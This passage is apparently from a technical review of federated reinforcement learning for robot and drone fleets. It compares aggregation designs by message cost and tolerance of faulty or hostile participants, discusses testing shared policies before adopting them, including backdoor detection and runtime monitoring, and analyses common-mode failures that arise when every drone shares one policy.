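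This takes only eight transfers, but the merging weights the robots' tables unequally. As described, the program gives equal weight to the table it carries and the next robot's table when it averages them. The fifth robot's table therefore has half the weight, the fourth's a quarter, and the first two robots' tables a sixteenth each. The fifth arena had no blocks, so the table with the most weight came from a robot that had met only walls. The program could weight all the tables equally by keeping count of how many it has merged.

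Rewards rose and the tables settled in all five arenas, although the table of a robot that learned alone settled faster because it covered only one arena. Nair and colleagues tested no faulty or hostile robots. While the program is visiting a robot, that robot has the same power as a server, because it could rewrite the table that all the others will receive. If the robot breaks down during the visit, the round is lost.

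The table compares the number of messages in one round or iteration. It leaves out LiuBei's occasional exchanges between servers.

| Design | Messages, 5 agents | Messages, 100 agents | Hostile agents tolerated | Hostile servers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with a robust rule | 10 | 200 | Fewer than half | None |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues, four servers | 25 | 500 | Fewer than half | One |
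| Jordan and colleagues, κ = 10 | 220 | 108,900 | Fewer than a quarter | No server |
| Nair and colleagues | 8 | 198 | None | No server |

### Testing a policy before adopting it

A drone can reject a policy it receives. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) asks randomly chosen agents to test each new shared model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. The models classify images, and an agent votes against a model if the model's errors on particular classes have changed more than usual since the last few rounds. On two image datasets, this method detected backdoors (hidden wrong responses to inputs that the attacker has chosen) with up to 100 per cent accuracy and a false-alarm rate of less than 5 per cent. None of the voting agents had images that would trigger the backdoor.

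BaFFLe protects against hostile agents as long as most agents in each round are honest, but a dishonest server could ignore their vote. An agent that decides for itself whether to adopt the shared model avoids this problem. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026), a participant adopts the shared model only if it is more accurate than its own, and otherwise keeps training its own. A similar rule would let the harbour drone refuse a policy suited to calmer air, whether that policy came from a dishonest server or from honest averaging.

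Testing is harder in reinforcement learning because a drone's recorded flights come from its old policy. The drone can reweight those flights by the ratio of their probabilities under the new and old policies, as FedPG-BR does, but the weights quickly become extreme. If the new policy gives each action on a flight a probability of 0.6 where the old one gave 0.5, the flight's weight after 100 decisions, or 25 seconds of flying, is about 83 million, so that one flight can determine the whole estimate.

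To avoid adopting a worse policy, a drone can calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return and keep the old policy unless the bound is higher than the old policy's return. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes this as a typical approach and tests it on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Its estimator accepted more improvements than simple weighting did and was about as safe. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) says that high-confidence methods based on a model of the environment need large amounts of data and work only in discrete settings, and it offers approximate methods instead. A drone with data from forty flights would probably reject many good policies.

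The test also covers only situations in the records. A policy that steers drones into a certain sign passes if no drone has photographed that sign. Monitoring in flight can catch some of these cases. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot's choice of actions becomes erratic or when a vision-language model classifies the robot as making no progress. Sentinel has no formal guarantees and detects failures only as they happen, which may be too late for a drone close to a wall.

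### The same blind spot in every drone

Jordan and colleagues describe the trusted server as a single point of failure and present DecByzPG as a way to eliminate it. DecByzPG does remove the single aggregator, but all the drones still fly nearly the same policy, and the agreement protocol is designed to keep their policies close.

If a building crew stretches a thin steel cable across a street, every drone that comes down the street will hit it. None of the five drones has encountered a cable before, and their shared policy treats the space as open air. This is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail in the same way because they share a defect.

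No part of the system failed in this example, since the clients sent honest updates and the server averaged them correctly. After a server fault, the operator can restore a checkpoint or switch to another server, but here every checkpoint has the same blind spot. Replicated servers and agreement protocols would copy it too. Removing it requires new experience or a designer who accounts for cables.

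Sharing a policy changes whether drones fail together more than it changes how many fail. Suppose any policy has a 10 per cent chance of failing to recognise a certain danger. In a fleet of five drones, the expected number with this flaw is 0.5, whether they share one policy or each have an independently trained one. With independent policies, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five drones have the flaw and a 59 per cent chance that none does. Sharing one policy raises those chances to 1 in 10 and 90 per cent. This may be a good trade for a fleet that delivers parcels, but for one that carries blood to hospitals, losing all five drones on one day could be far worse than losing one on each of five days.

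The drones would all crash together only if the danger appeared everywhere at once, as a storm or a low sun might. If the danger were a single cable, they would crash one after another, and the operator could ground the fleet after the first crash. Grounding the fleet is easier with a server. In a DecByzPG fleet, which has no server, if the operator retrained one drone to avoid cables, the agreement protocol would treat its parameters as an outlier and pull the drone back to the old policy. The operator would need a separate channel that could change every drone at once, and anyone who captured that channel would have the power of a dishonest server.

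There is little direct evidence on fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on a training run with 96 real robots that had 19 fault events, or one every 22 minutes. Some faults stopped several robots together, as when four neighbouring robots stopped within two minutes of one another because their host ran out of memory. After a typical event the fleet completed 99 per cent as many episodes as before, and never less than 88 per cent. This shows that a large fleet can keep working through local machine faults, including those that stop several robots. It doesn't show what happens when the policy itself is wrong, because a fault in a host stops only the robots that depend on it.

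*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares six robot policies trained on identical data to handle a bowl. One missed the bowl nine times, and three never did. Separately trained policies can therefore have different weaknesses even when their data is the same, and a fleet that shares one policy gives up this variety. But the evaluation covers only one task and doesn't measure how often a whole fleet would fail together.

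Variety has limits too. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when a group of AI models votes on decisions, different models can still fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. Five policies that learned in the same simulator, which had no cables, would probably all miss the cable, so voting wouldn't help.

Supporters of a shared policy can reply that it has fewer blind spots because it has learned from more environments. If one drone has encountered a cable, the other four benefit from its experience. *Federated reinforcement learning for robot motion planning with zero-shot generalization* (2024) aims for a shared policy that works in new environments without further training. Nair and colleagues expect their merged table to help a robot learn faster in a new arena, though they didn't test this.

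The better evidence comes from *Beyond Easy Clients*, where both the equal average and FedDIA did clearly better in the unfamiliar warehouse than a robot that had trained alone. FRL-FI also found that federated agents withstood faults better than a single agent. Both results come from simulations and measure how often a policy fails on average, not how many members of a fleet fail in the same situation.

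The two arguments are compatible. If wider experience lowers the chance of a blind spot from 10 to 4 per cent, the expected number of blind drones falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Because the drones share one policy, the chance that all five are blind is also 4 per cent. That is 4,000 times the 0.001 per cent chance for five independent policies that each have a 10 per cent chance of a blind spot. It is not known how independent real policies would be, so the true ratio could be far smaller.

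An operator can keep some variety by running each new policy on one drone for a week while the others keep the old one. This would expose a fault that the latest rounds of training introduced, but it wouldn't help with the cable, because the old policy can't recognise it either.
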